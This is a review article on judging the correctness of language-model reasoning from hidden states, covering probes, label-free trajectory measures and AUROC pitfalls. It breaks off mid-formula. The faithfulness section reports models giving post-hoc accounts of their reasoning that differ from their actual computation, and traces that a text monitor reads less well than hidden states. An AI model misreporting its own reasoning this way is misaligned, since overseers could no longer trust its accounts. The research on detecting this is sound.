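# Reading the quality of a language model's reasoning from its hidden states, and the limits of doing so

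## Hidden states and how readings of them are scored

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. For each token, the network computes many intermediate numbers that the user never sees. Some of these numbers differ, on average, between attempts at a problem that end in a right answer and those that end in a wrong one. Researchers have therefore tried to use them to judge a model's reasoning, ideally while the model is still running, so that they can abandon an attempt that will probably fail or pick the best of several answers. They disagree about how well this works and how to interpret the numbers.

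Most of the research is on reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their working at length before they answer. A trace is the working a model writes in one attempt at one problem.

### How a trace grows

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe the writing of a trace as a loop. The user's question is the starting sequence S₀. The network M runs on the sequence and yields one token, which joins the end of the sequence, and the network runs again on the result:

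S₍ₖ₊₁₎ = S₍ₖ₎ ⊕ M(S₍ₖ₎)

where ⊕ means "append". Only the tokens carry information from one round to the next. (Real systems do store some intermediate results between rounds, but only to save time, since the network could recompute them from the tokens.) Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word in each interval. Such a person might do several sums mentally and write down only the result, or use abbreviations that an onlooker would misread.

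Within a round, each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that the network looks up in a table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain, a layer has two parts. Attention gathers information from the vectors at this and earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block transforms the vector at the current position. Each part adds its result to what was already there. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the update at layer ℓ is

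h₍ℓ₎ = h₍ℓ₋₁₎ + Δ(attention) + Δ(feed-forward)

The hidden state h₍ℓ₎ is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token. "Activations" is the general word for a model's internal values. The model uses one more matrix to turn the last layer's hidden state at the newest token into probabilities for the next token, so the output is a function of that hidden state.

Every token has one hidden state per layer, so the hidden states of a trace form a grid of tokens by layers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which has the widely used Llama architecture, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. A 1,000-token trace from this model yields 32,000 hidden states, or about 131 million numbers. Any reading has to select some cells of the grid and reduce them to a score.

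*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) measures two distances between hidden states. The first is between consecutive tokens at the same layer, and it shows how much the state shifts as the text advances. The second is between consecutive layers at the same token, and it shows how much each layer changes that token's hidden state.

### Probes, label-free measures and output-based checks

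A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict some property, here whether an answer is correct. To build one, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, cut each reasoning trace into chunks wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new approach. A second language model extracted each chunk's answer, if any, and marked it right or wrong against the known solution. Zhang and colleagues then trained a very small network to estimate the probability that a chunk's answer was right from the last-layer hidden state at the chunk's final token. In many cases a single weighted sum of the hidden state's entries was enough.

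The known solution supplies the ground truth, an independent standard for judging whether an answer is right or wrong, such as a reference answer or a passing test. Ground truth is needed both to label the examples used to train a probe of correctness and to evaluate the probe on new examples.

A label-free measure is a fixed formula applied to hidden states, with no training on right and wrong answers. In *Tracing the Traces*, Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) divide a trace into 500-token segments and average the hidden states within each. For every layer, they take the distance between the first segment's average and the last one's and divide it by the number of segments. They then average over layers. The result, which they call Net Change, can be computed without knowing the problem's answer.

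Labels still tend to be used at some stage. Vilas and colleagues also add up all the movement between successive segments, and they found that traces with more total movement were less often correct. They reversed the total's sign before comparing it with other scores, but they needed labelled traces to know to do this. Furuya and Tanimura also developed their formula by looking at where correct and incorrect traces differed.

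An output-based check uses the model's text or token probabilities and does not read its hidden states. The simplest is to run the model ten times on the same problem and trust an answer more if most of the runs agree on it. Other checks average the probabilities of the chosen tokens, ask the model how confident it is, or have a person or another model read the trace. Most of these need no ground truth to set up, though one can also use labeled answers to fit a classifier to output probabilities, as one would fit a probe. Showing that any score tracks correctness, however, requires checking it against answers already known to be right or wrong.

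### Ranking and calibration

The usual yardstick is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Its meaning is simpler than its name. Hanley and McNeil (1982), writing about medical diagnosis, showed that it equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For reasoning, replace the patients with traces:

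AUROC = P(correct trace scores higher) + ½ · P(the two scores tie)

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them all changes nothing.

Which pairs of traces go into the comparison matters a great deal. Suppose a model attempts two problems ten times each. It gets 8 attempts right on Problem 1 and 2 right on Problem 2. A score gives every trace on Problem 1 a 1 and every trace on Problem 2 a 0. There are 10 correct and 10 incorrect traces, hence 100 pairs:

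| Correct trace from | Incorrect trace from | Pairs | Result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | Problem 2 | 8 × 8 = 64 | correct trace scores higher | 64 |
| Problem 1 | Problem 1 | 8 × 2 = 16 | tie | 8 |
| Problem 2 | Problem 2 | 2 × 8 = 16 | tie | 8 |
| Problem 2 | Problem 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 | correct trace scores lower | 0 |

The credits add up to 80 out of 100, so the pooled AUROC, which compares traces from all problems together, is 0.80. The within-problem AUROC compares only correct and incorrect traces for the same problem. It is 0.50 here because all such pairs are ties. The score separates the easy problem from the hard one but cannot tell a correct attempt from an incorrect one at the same problem, even though its pooled AUROC looks respectable. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same example, with 9 and 1 correct instead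 of 8 and 2, to make this point about token probabilities, so the problem is not specific to hidden states.

A predictor like this, which depends only on the problem's difficulty and not on the attempt, is called a difficulty baseline. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a study of AI agents carrying out tasks, reports a difficulty baseline with a pooled AUROC of 0.945 but an AUROC of exactly 0.5 within tasks. Pooled AUROC is a weighted average of comparisons within problems and between them, and in that study more than 99.9% of the weight fell on comparisons between different combinations of model and task. When researchers collect only one trace per problem, there are no within-problem pairs to compare.

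Pooled AUROC is still informative for deciding which problems to hand to a stronger model, because that decision needs a score that separates problems. Choosing among ten answers to one problem requires the within-problem figure instead.

A score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability, so that 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. Researchers commonly measure departures from this with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. A probe can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. Zhang and colleagues trained one probe on a set of logic puzzles and tested it on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Its AUROC was 0.81, about the same as for a probe trained on AIME itself, but its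 calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.10 for the AIME-trained probe. The probe trained on puzzles could therefore be used to rank AIME answers, but a rule such as "stop once the score passes 0.9" would be unreliable.

A score that depends only on the problem can be perfectly calibrated and still not help in choosing between two attempts at the same problem. If the scores in the two-problem example are 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 1 and 0, they are perfectly calibrated, because 80% of the traces scored 0.8 are correct and 20% of those scored 0.2 are correct. The order of the scores is unchanged, so the within-problem AUROC is still 0.50.

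### Right answers, sound reasoning and faithful traces

All of these figures concern whether the answer is right. But people often use "quality of reasoning" to mean whether the steps justify the answer, or whether the written trace reflects the computation that produced it.

A right answer can follow from bad reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of simplifying 16/64 by striking out the two sixes, which leaves the correct answer, 1/4. Striking out the threes in 13/39 the same way gives 1/9, but the true value is 1/3. Because 1/4 matches the answer key, a probe trained on that key learns to count the flawed reasoning in the first case as a success.

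How often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning depends on the models and on how strictly the reasoning is graded. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) had three language models grade each step and called a trace flawed if its average fell below 0.8 out of 1, so one wrong step in four was enough. By that standard, 50 to 69% of the correct answers from three small models from 2023 and 2024 came with flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues tested stronger models on 32 problems, chosen because a weaker model's correct answers to them all rested on unsound reasoning. The flawed share was 4 of 29 for GPT-5 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini, both OpenAI models from 2025. These shares would probably be lower on ordinary problems.

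*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual training label, final-answer correctness, also groups failed traces that a single step ruined with those where another attempt would have succeeded.

Faithfulness is the question of whether the trace reflects the computation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a trace as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the trace, and unfaithful when the model can take a shortcut from prompt to answer, even if the trace reads sensibly. Such shortcuts seem to exist. When Mang and colleagues made a small model answer competition problems without any working, the right answer was among its top 64 candidates for 33 to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark.

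A model's account of its reasoning can be sound or faithful without being both. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the internal steps by which the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit. Asked afterwards how it got 95, the model describes carrying the 1, the standard school method. The answer is right and the method is sound, but the model did not use it. This was an explanation after the fact, not a trace written on the way to the answer. Conversely, a model that really did cancel the sixes, and wrote that it had, would have produced a faithful trace of bad reasoning.

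Earlier work summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests that reasoning traces tend to be faithful when the model needs its written reasoning to get the answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) report results consistent with this in *Reasoning Theater*. Their probes could predict a model's final answer from its hidden states long before a text monitor could, and the gap was widest on easy recall questions.

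Most of the dispute over hidden states is about whether they show that an answer is right, and there are roughly four positions. Zhang and colleagues hold that trained probes, often very simple classifiers, can read correctness from hidden states. Vilas and colleagues, like Furuya and Tanimura, find that measures of how the states change can also separate correct traces from incorrect ones, without using labels. Others think that outputs serve about as well. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicts when a model's physics answers are sensitive to shortcuts, and its predictor fitted to output entropy (how spread out the token probabilities are) was statistically indistinguishable from a hidden-state probe. Sceptics, including Bulut in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), argue that high scores from internal signals mostly reflect something other than the quality of the attempt, above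 all the difficulty of the problem.

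## The case for trained probes: correctness can be read from hidden states

Researchers who favour trained probes usually claim both that a model's hidden states carry information about whether its answer is right and that the model makes poor use of this information when it writes. Zhang and colleagues, for example, conclude that reasoning models "encode a notion of correctness yet fail to exploit it". The evidence is much stronger for the first claim than for the second.

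### Reading the answer token

The idea of reading correctness from hidden states is older than reasoning models. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) probed four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets, including trivia, common-sense questions and maths. They wanted to know which token of a response a probe should read. If a model writes a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut, only the word "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right.

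Probes did best on the hidden state at the last token of the answer. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, using that token instead of the last token of the whole response raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on maths. The best AUROC from token probabilities was 0.75 on trivia and 0.71 on maths. The gap was smaller for Llama 3 8B Instruct, where the probe scored 0.83 against 0.79 on trivia and 0.95 against 0.89 on maths.

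Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy rose on all three tasks, with gains of 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions. One such group was trivia questions to which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time and the right answer at least once. Because all 30 answers respond to the same question, the probe could not succeed just by detecting which questions were easy. The gains partly reflect how the groups were defined, since a majority vote is bound to fail when most of the answers are wrong in the same way. Still, the probe often selected a right answer that the model rarely gave.

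*Inside-Out* (2025) later formally defined such "hidden knowledge" and reported an extreme case in which a model knew an answer perfectly by that definition but was very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated sampling.

### From short answers to long traces

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, expresses doubt and tries again, so one trace can contain many answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore cut traces into chunks and used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, to label each chunk's answer separately. They merged any chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk with one. Each training example pairs the last-layer hidden state at the end of a chunk, e, with a label y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because of attention, e can reflect the problem and every earlier attempt as well as the current chunk.

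The probe turns e into a probability:

p = σ(ReLU(e·W₁ + b₁)·W₂ + b₂)

W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned weights, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues tried versions with 32 or 16 intermediate numbers, and one with none, which reduces the probe to a weighted sum of the entries of e. They kept the smallest of the ten most accurate versions, which was the weighted sum for 15 of their 24 combinations of model and dataset.

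Strong models get most answers right, so a probe could score well in training by calling everything correct. The loss function, which training tries to make small, counteracts this:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ [w·α·y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)]

Here N is the number of examples and w is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. On MATH, a set of competition problems, 77% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's training answers were right, so w is about 0.30. With α = 1, the right and wrong answers have equal total weight. Zhang and colleagues tuned α separately for each probe.

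The weighting also shifts the scores. With α = 2, the value used for this probe, the expected loss for an answer with an 80% chance of being right is lowest at a score of about 0.71. Training this way therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe is calibrated, and its calibration has to be measured.

### Ranking, calibration and transfer

Five of the six open reasoning models were Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on traces from the larger DeepSeek-R1, and the sixth was QwQ-32B. The four datasets were GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH, AIME and KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic puzzles).

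For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probes' AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic. The KnowLogic figure is below the 0.7 that Zhang and colleagues report as the minimum for all their probes. Probes on larger models generally did better, and the one for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model exceeded 0.9 on AIME. That result rests on only 104 answers to 25 problems, because they discarded problems on which the model exceeded its length limit. All these figures pool answers across problems, so some of the signal may come from differences in problem difficulty.

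Zhang and colleagues describe the expected calibration error as below 0.1. Their own results are more mixed:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
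| QwQ-32B | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Eighteen of the 24 values are below 0.1, three are 0.10 and three are higher. Four of the six exceptions are on AIME, where the training problems came from the 1983 to 2024 contests and the test problems from 2025. The smaller Llama model got 35% of its answers right on the older problems, but the probe's accuracy, precision and recall imply that it got only about 12% right on the new ones. Probabilities learned from the old contests would therefore tend to be too high. The probe classified 85% of the new answers correctly, while calling every answer wrong would have been correct about 88% of the time. The probe was still useful for ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.80.

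A probe trained on GSM8K answers from the same Llama model scored 0.80 on MATH, close to the 0.84 of a probe trained on MATH. On KnowLogic, the GSM8K probe scored 0.56, not far above chance. Transfer could fail even within maths. For QwQ-32B, a probe trained on MATH scored only 0.55 on GSM8K. Orgad and colleagues had already found that probes transfer mainly between tasks that need similar skills, and that on other tasks their probes rarely beat token probabilities.

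Zhang and colleagues also probed an ordinary Llama model that had no training on long traces, and the probe did much worse on MATH. They suggest that such training strengthens the encoding of correctness. But the comparison has two weaknesses. The ordinary model gives one answer per problem, so its probe had at most about 1,000 training examples, against 6,259 for the reasoning model. The probe also read the last token of the whole response. For a closely related Llama model, Orgad and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.82 on maths from that position and 0.95 from the answer itself. Ordinary models may therefore encode correctness more strongly than these results show.

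### Before the answer is written

Zhang and colleagues tested whether probes can forecast correctness, rather than only check a finished answer, by training them on hidden states from paragraphs part-way through a chunk. Accuracy peaked at 79% near the answer. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through the chunk, 10 points lower at the midpoint and 5 points lower just before the end. However, most of this model's MATH answers were right, so always predicting "right" would probably have matched the early figures.

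*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) also found that correctness was easier to predict from later hidden states. Classifiers using hidden states from late reasoning steps predicted whether the final answer was correct with an average AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.63 for early steps. Counting the steps in the finished trace gave 0.649. The late-step classifiers still predicted correctness when the test sets contained correct and incorrect traces of similar length.

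*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) provides the cleanest early test. It studies an unusual model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin gave the model small logic puzzles and kept only the traces that had not stated an answer within their first 48 tokens. A probe on those tokens' hidden states predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the token probabilities. On a second set of puzzles, Kirin paired right and wrong traces for the same puzzle, so differences in puzzle difficulty could not affect the comparison. The probe scored the right trace higher in 74% of 73 pairs. But a language model fine-tuned to judge the same 48 tokens from their text did about as well, so much of the information was also in the text.

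A probe can predict whether a model's answer will be correct even before the model starts writing it. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 444 programming tasks from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. The model's first attempt passed the tests on 40% of the tasks. A probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt predicted which first attempts would pass with an AUROC of 0.881.

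Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, and prompt length alone gave 0.657. To remove its effect, Di Cicco took each of the hidden state's 2,560 entries, xⱼ, and fitted a straight line on the training tasks that predicts the entry from the number of prompt tokens, n. Subtracting the prediction leaves

xⱼ′ = xⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼ·n)

where aⱼ and bⱼ are the fitted intercept and slope. A new probe trained on these remainders still reached 0.842. Di Cicco also tried more flexible models of prompt length, and none beat 0.657, so length explains little of the result.

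The adjustment does not control for anything else about the prompt, such as its topic or vocabulary. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe with a stronger baseline, a classifier based on which words the prompt contains. The goal was to predict whether at least one of five attempts at a LiveCodeBench task would pass. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, the probe scored 0.91, the word classifier 0.86 and prompt length 0.64. Using the word classifier as the baseline instead of prompt length therefore cut the probe's lead from 0.27 to 0.05.

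A probe applied before the model attempts a problem can only measure how hard the problem is for that model, but this is still more informative than a generic difficulty rating. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested their probes on competition problems with difficulty scores derived from human students' results. The probes predicted the failures of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, better than the human scores did.

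The probe's forecasts got worse when the model reasoned for longer. On maths problems, raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning setting from low to high increased its accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% but reduced the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. One possible explanation is that less of the outcome is determined before a long trace begins. However, a small neural network given the same hidden states scored 0.76 at the high setting, so some of the information may still be there in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

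Probes can also help assess code after the model has written it. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, describe earlier work that derived a score from the difference between the hidden states of correct and incorrect programs. This score was a better guide to the correctness of candidate programs than token probabilities or the model's stated confidence. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), however, found no such consistent advantage in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, which studied six diffusion language models. These models write code by repeatedly revising a partly blank text. Probes could separate their passing programs from failing ones, but were not consistently better than the models' confidence.

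### Decoding the correct sum

All these probes output a single judgement, right or wrong. In a simpler setting, researchers have decoded the correct answer itself. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, sums of two three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. They read the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model writes the total, and tried to decode the hundreds digit. The model got that digit wrong in all but one of its 3,329 errors.

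One of their probes exploits the fact that the model seems to arrange digits in a circle. It uses two learned vectors, w₁ and w₂, to project the hidden state x onto a plane, and reads the digit from the angle, as one reads the hour from a clock:

θ = atan2(w₁·x, w₂·x), digit = 10·θ / 2π

One set of probes was trained to predict the digit the model was about to write, and another set to predict the true digit. In the last layers, both kinds were right more than 90% of the time. The model got about half of the sums in the dataset wrong, so the probes for the true digit must have found it in roughly 80% or more of the cases where the model wrote a wrong one.

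The probe might be doing the addition itself. Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 5 of 26, where probes could already decode the digits of the two numbers with 88 to 100% accuracy. If the probes were adding, they should have found the total there too, but they could do so only in much later layers. The test is not conclusive, because a probe trained on 560 sums may simply fail to learn addition from digits stored in that form. Sun and colleagues draw the weaker conclusion that the late layers hold partial, noisy information about the correct total, which the probe refines and the model does not fully decode in its output.

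An error detector can compare the two decoded digits and flag a sum when they differ. Sun and colleagues built detectors this way and trained a small network directly on right and wrong sums. Most of the detectors were more than 90% accurate, and some approached 95%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A detector's flags would be less reliable in ordinary use, because the model gets only about 1% of such sums wrong. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect sums. In 10,000 sums it would catch about 99 of the 104 errors, but it would also flag about 495 correct sums, so only about one in six flagged sums would be wrong.

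The detectors also worked on word problems. Sun and colleagues took GSM8K problems that need only addition, put in new three-digit numbers and had the model write each step as an equation. Detectors trained on bare sums identified wrong steps with about 85% accuracy, nearly as well as detectors trained on the word problems. When the model could write its steps freely, the best detector reached 72% accuracy. The model therefore seems to represent sums in much the same way in word problems as in bare arithmetic, although the signal is harder to read in ordinary prose.

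### Does the model leave the information unused?

Zhang and colleagues base their second claim on an early-stopping experiment. They ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama reasoning model on 500 MATH problems, with a limit of 10,000 tokens per problem. The probe scored each intermediate answer, and once a score passed a threshold, they cut the trace there and took that answer as final.

With a threshold of 0.85, using the probe to stop early saved 24% of the tokens. Accuracy was 88.2%, against 88.6% for full traces, a difference of about two problems. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% of the tokens with no change in accuracy. With a similar number of tokens, accuracy was 87.4% when stopping with the probe and about 82.5% when stopping after a fixed number of answers.

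This is good evidence that the model often keeps writing after reaching an answer it will not improve on, but weaker evidence that it has knowledge it fails to use. The probe learned from about 1,000 problems with known answers, and it may have found a pattern that the model's own computation does not use. Stopping after a fixed number of answers is also an easy rule to beat. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the probe with a rule based on token probabilities, or with stopping when the model repeats an answer.

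*ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) raises further objections. Zhang and colleagues never changed the hidden states to see whether the answers changed too, and they read only the last layer, after nearly all of the model's computation. The signal is not confined to that layer, however. *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) found it about as strong in the middle of a 32-layer Llama model. The token limit also matters, since 56.7% of traces exceeded 10,000 tokens when Nwadike and colleagues ran a similar 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025. MATH was public before the models were trained, so a probe might partly detect memorised answers.

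To avoid benchmark leakage, Nwadike and colleagues trained a model of only 3 million parameters from scratch on a version of Countdown, a game in which players combine six numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, multiplying 6 by 75 leads to a dead end, but 10 × 50 − 75 works. The model writes out its search, including where it backtracks. Probes predicted whether its final answer would be right, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end of the trace. A model can therefore carry a strong correctness signal without having been trained on a leaked benchmark.

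Nwadike and colleagues then tried steering, which means adding a vector to a model's hidden states or other activations as it runs to change its output. They used the directions their probes had found, the average difference between correct and incorrect traces, and vectors optimised to make correct answers more likely. None of these helped consistently. In one of the best cases, steering corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong. Steering all 22 of the model's attention heads with the probes' directions corrected 3 answers and made 7 correct ones wrong.

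Miglani and colleagues got a similar result with their code models. Pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction did not reliably improve the code, but pushing them the opposite way made it worse, which suggests that the direction has some influence on the output. Failed steering doesn't count against the claim that correctness can be read from hidden states, since a direction can carry information about correctness even if pushing along it doesn't improve the output. But it does make it harder to argue that the model has a usable judgement of its own work and ignores it.

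Sun and colleagues tried to correct the model more directly, by telling it where it had gone wrong. Their detector flagged 200 of 685 steps in the addition word problems, and 178 of those were real errors. After each flagged step, they added a sentence such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the sum. With the best wording, the model left all 22 correct steps unchanged but fixed only 21 of the 178 errors. Yet probes could usually decode the correct hundreds digit at steps like these.

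## The case for label-free measures: how hidden states move shows how well a model reasons

Probes are trained on labelled answers, while label-free measures rely on an assumption about good reasoning, that hidden states change differently when a model works through a problem than when it repeats itself or recalls a fact. Text length and the model's final confidence can both miss this difference. A trace may be long because the problem needs many steps, or because the model keeps returning to the same mistake. A model can also be confident in an answer simply because its trace leads up to it, even if the trace is wrong.

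Some of the main measures track how hidden states change from layer to layer, others how they change from one part of the trace to the next, and the most recent combines the two.

### From layer to layer

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, look at how a response changes as it passes through the layers. For each layer, they average the hidden states of all the tokens in the response. This leaves one vector per layer, from h₀ (the vectors looked up in the table) to h₍L₎ (the last layer), and they treat the sequence as a path. Each step along it has a length M, the distance between two neighbouring vectors, and an angle A between them. To make responses comparable, they divide each by its value for a direct jump from h₀ to h₍L₎:

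CoE-R = (1/L) · Σ [M(h₍ℓ₎, h₍ℓ₊₁₎) / M(h₀, h₍L₎) − A(h₍ℓ₎, h₍ℓ₊₁₎) / A(h₀, h₍L₎)]

The score is high when the path makes a long detour but turns little at each step. Wang and colleagues chose the signs after finding that one model's correct responses had longer detours and smaller angles than its incorrect ones. They liken the detour to slow, deliberate thinking in people, but this analogy only motivates the formula.

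An unusually large angle can dominate CoE-R, so the paper also proposes CoE-C. It treats each step as an arrow with length M and direction A, averages the arrows, and takes the length of the result. Longer steps raise the score, and steps in different directions lower it because their arrows partly cancel out.

Wang and colleagues tested both scores on seven ordinary language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. On maths, CoE-C had an average AUROC of 0.75. The best of ten alternatives, the entropy of the token probabilities, had 0.66. CoE-C also led by 0.06 to 0.08 on reasoning, general knowledge and reading comprehension. But the choice of formula mattered a great deal. Although both scores use the same lengths and angles, CoE-C scored 0.77 on maths for Qwen1.5-7B, while CoE-R scored 0.38, which is worse than chance.

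Averaging over tokens also discards their order. In a long trace, an abandoned first attempt and the final derivation go into the same average. Furuya and Tanimura tested CoE-C on five reasoning models with MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and it beat chance on only one model.

### From one part of the trace to the next

Vilas and colleagues keep the order. Net Change, described earlier, compares the average hidden states of the first and last 500-token segments. They call the total distance travelled between successive segments Cumulative Change. Their third measure, Aligned Change, captures how directly the hidden states move towards where they end up. If vₙ is the step from segment n − 1 to segment n, and u is the overall displacement from the first segment to the last, then

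Aligned Change = average of cos(vₙ, u) over all steps and layers

The cosine is 1 when a step points in the same direction as the overall displacement, 0 when the two are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a model had one layer and hidden states of only two numbers, and a trace had three segments with averages (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4). The distance from the first average to the last is 5. Dividing by the three segments gives a Net Change of 5/3, or about 1.67. Cumulative Change is 3 + 4 = 7. The cosines between each step and the overall change are 0.6 and 0.8, so Aligned Change is their average, 0.7. If the middle average were (1.5, 2) instead, the path would be straight. Net Change would still be 1.67, but Cumulative Change would fall to 5 and Aligned Change would rise to 1.

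Correct traces tended to look more like the straight path. Vilas and colleagues generated five traces per problem with each of three reasoning models of about 14 billion parameters. The problems came from AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions) and a set of route-planning puzzles. The average AUROC was 0.71 for Net Change, 0.74 for Cumulative Change with its sign reversed, and 0.73 for Aligned Change. Measures based on steps between layers were less reliable. One of them, based on step lengths, had an AUROC of 0.80 on AIME with one model and 0.30 with another.

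The comparison with confidence is less clear than it looks. Three confidence measures averaged only 0.44 to 0.59, but they were computed from just the token the model would write after the prompt "Final Answer:". Two of them, entropy and perplexity, also rise as the model becomes less confident, and Vilas and colleagues seem not to have reversed their signs as they did for Cumulative Change. Entropy scored 0.23 for Phi-4-reasoning-plus on GPQA. Treating low entropy as a sign of a right answer would raise this to 0.77, better than all three trajectory measures. Averaged over all models and tasks, however, the reversed entropy score would still be below 0.6.

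The signal also appears before the trace is finished. Vilas and colleagues recomputed Net Change and Cumulative Change every 500 tokens, and AUROC could exceed 0.6 within the first 4,000 tokens. Both measures depend directly on length, because Net Change is divided by the number of segments and Cumulative Change grows with every step.

### How late a prediction settles

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, return to the layers but examine each token separately. They apply the model's output matrix, which normally acts only on the last layer, to every earlier layer to get a provisional prediction of the next token at each depth. They then measure how far each provisional prediction is from the final one, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

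A token "settles" at the first layer where this divergence is 0.5 or less. A token that settles only in roughly the last 15% of layers (layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model) counts as a "deep-thinking token". The score for a trace is its deep-thinking ratio, the share of its tokens that settle this late. In the paper's example, words such as "and" settle early, while numbers that follow an equals sign tend to settle late.

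To test the deep-thinking ratio, Chen and colleagues sampled 25 responses to each question from eight model configurations on four benchmarks. They sorted the responses into five equal groups by score and calculated the correlation between a group's score and its accuracy. The average correlation was 0.687 for the ratio, 0.605 for the best confidence measure, and 0.594 for token count with its sign reversed so that shorter responses score higher. These correlations are not comparable to AUROC. Averaging removes most of the variation, so a correlation between five group averages can be close to 1 even if the score separates individual traces poorly.

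The deep-thinking ratio's lead over length comes from a single configuration. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger version of GPT-OSS-20B, has three reasoning settings. At the lowest one, longer responses were more often correct on three of the four benchmarks, so the reversed token count scored badly. Without that configuration, the average is about 0.75 for the reversed token count and 0.68 for the ratio, so the lead does not show that the ratio is generally the better predictor. The ratio still has some value, because it was positively correlated with correctness on all four benchmarks in the configuration where the usual rule about length failed, and a user may not know in advance whether longer responses will be more or less accurate.

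The result also depends on how one measures the distance between predictions. With GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on AIME 2025, the correlation was 0.87 for the Jensen–Shannon version and −0.70 for a version using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard way to compare probability distributions.

### Combining tokens and layers

Furuya and Tanimura argue that earlier measures average away too much. Vilas and colleagues merge 500 tokens at a time and give all layers equal weight, so a brief burst of activity at a few layers may disappear. Furuya and Tanimura's own measure is called StALT, for Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition. It starts from the two distances introduced earlier, for the hidden state h[t, ℓ] at token t and layer ℓ:

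time change[t, ℓ] = ‖h[t, ℓ] − h[t−1, ℓ]‖

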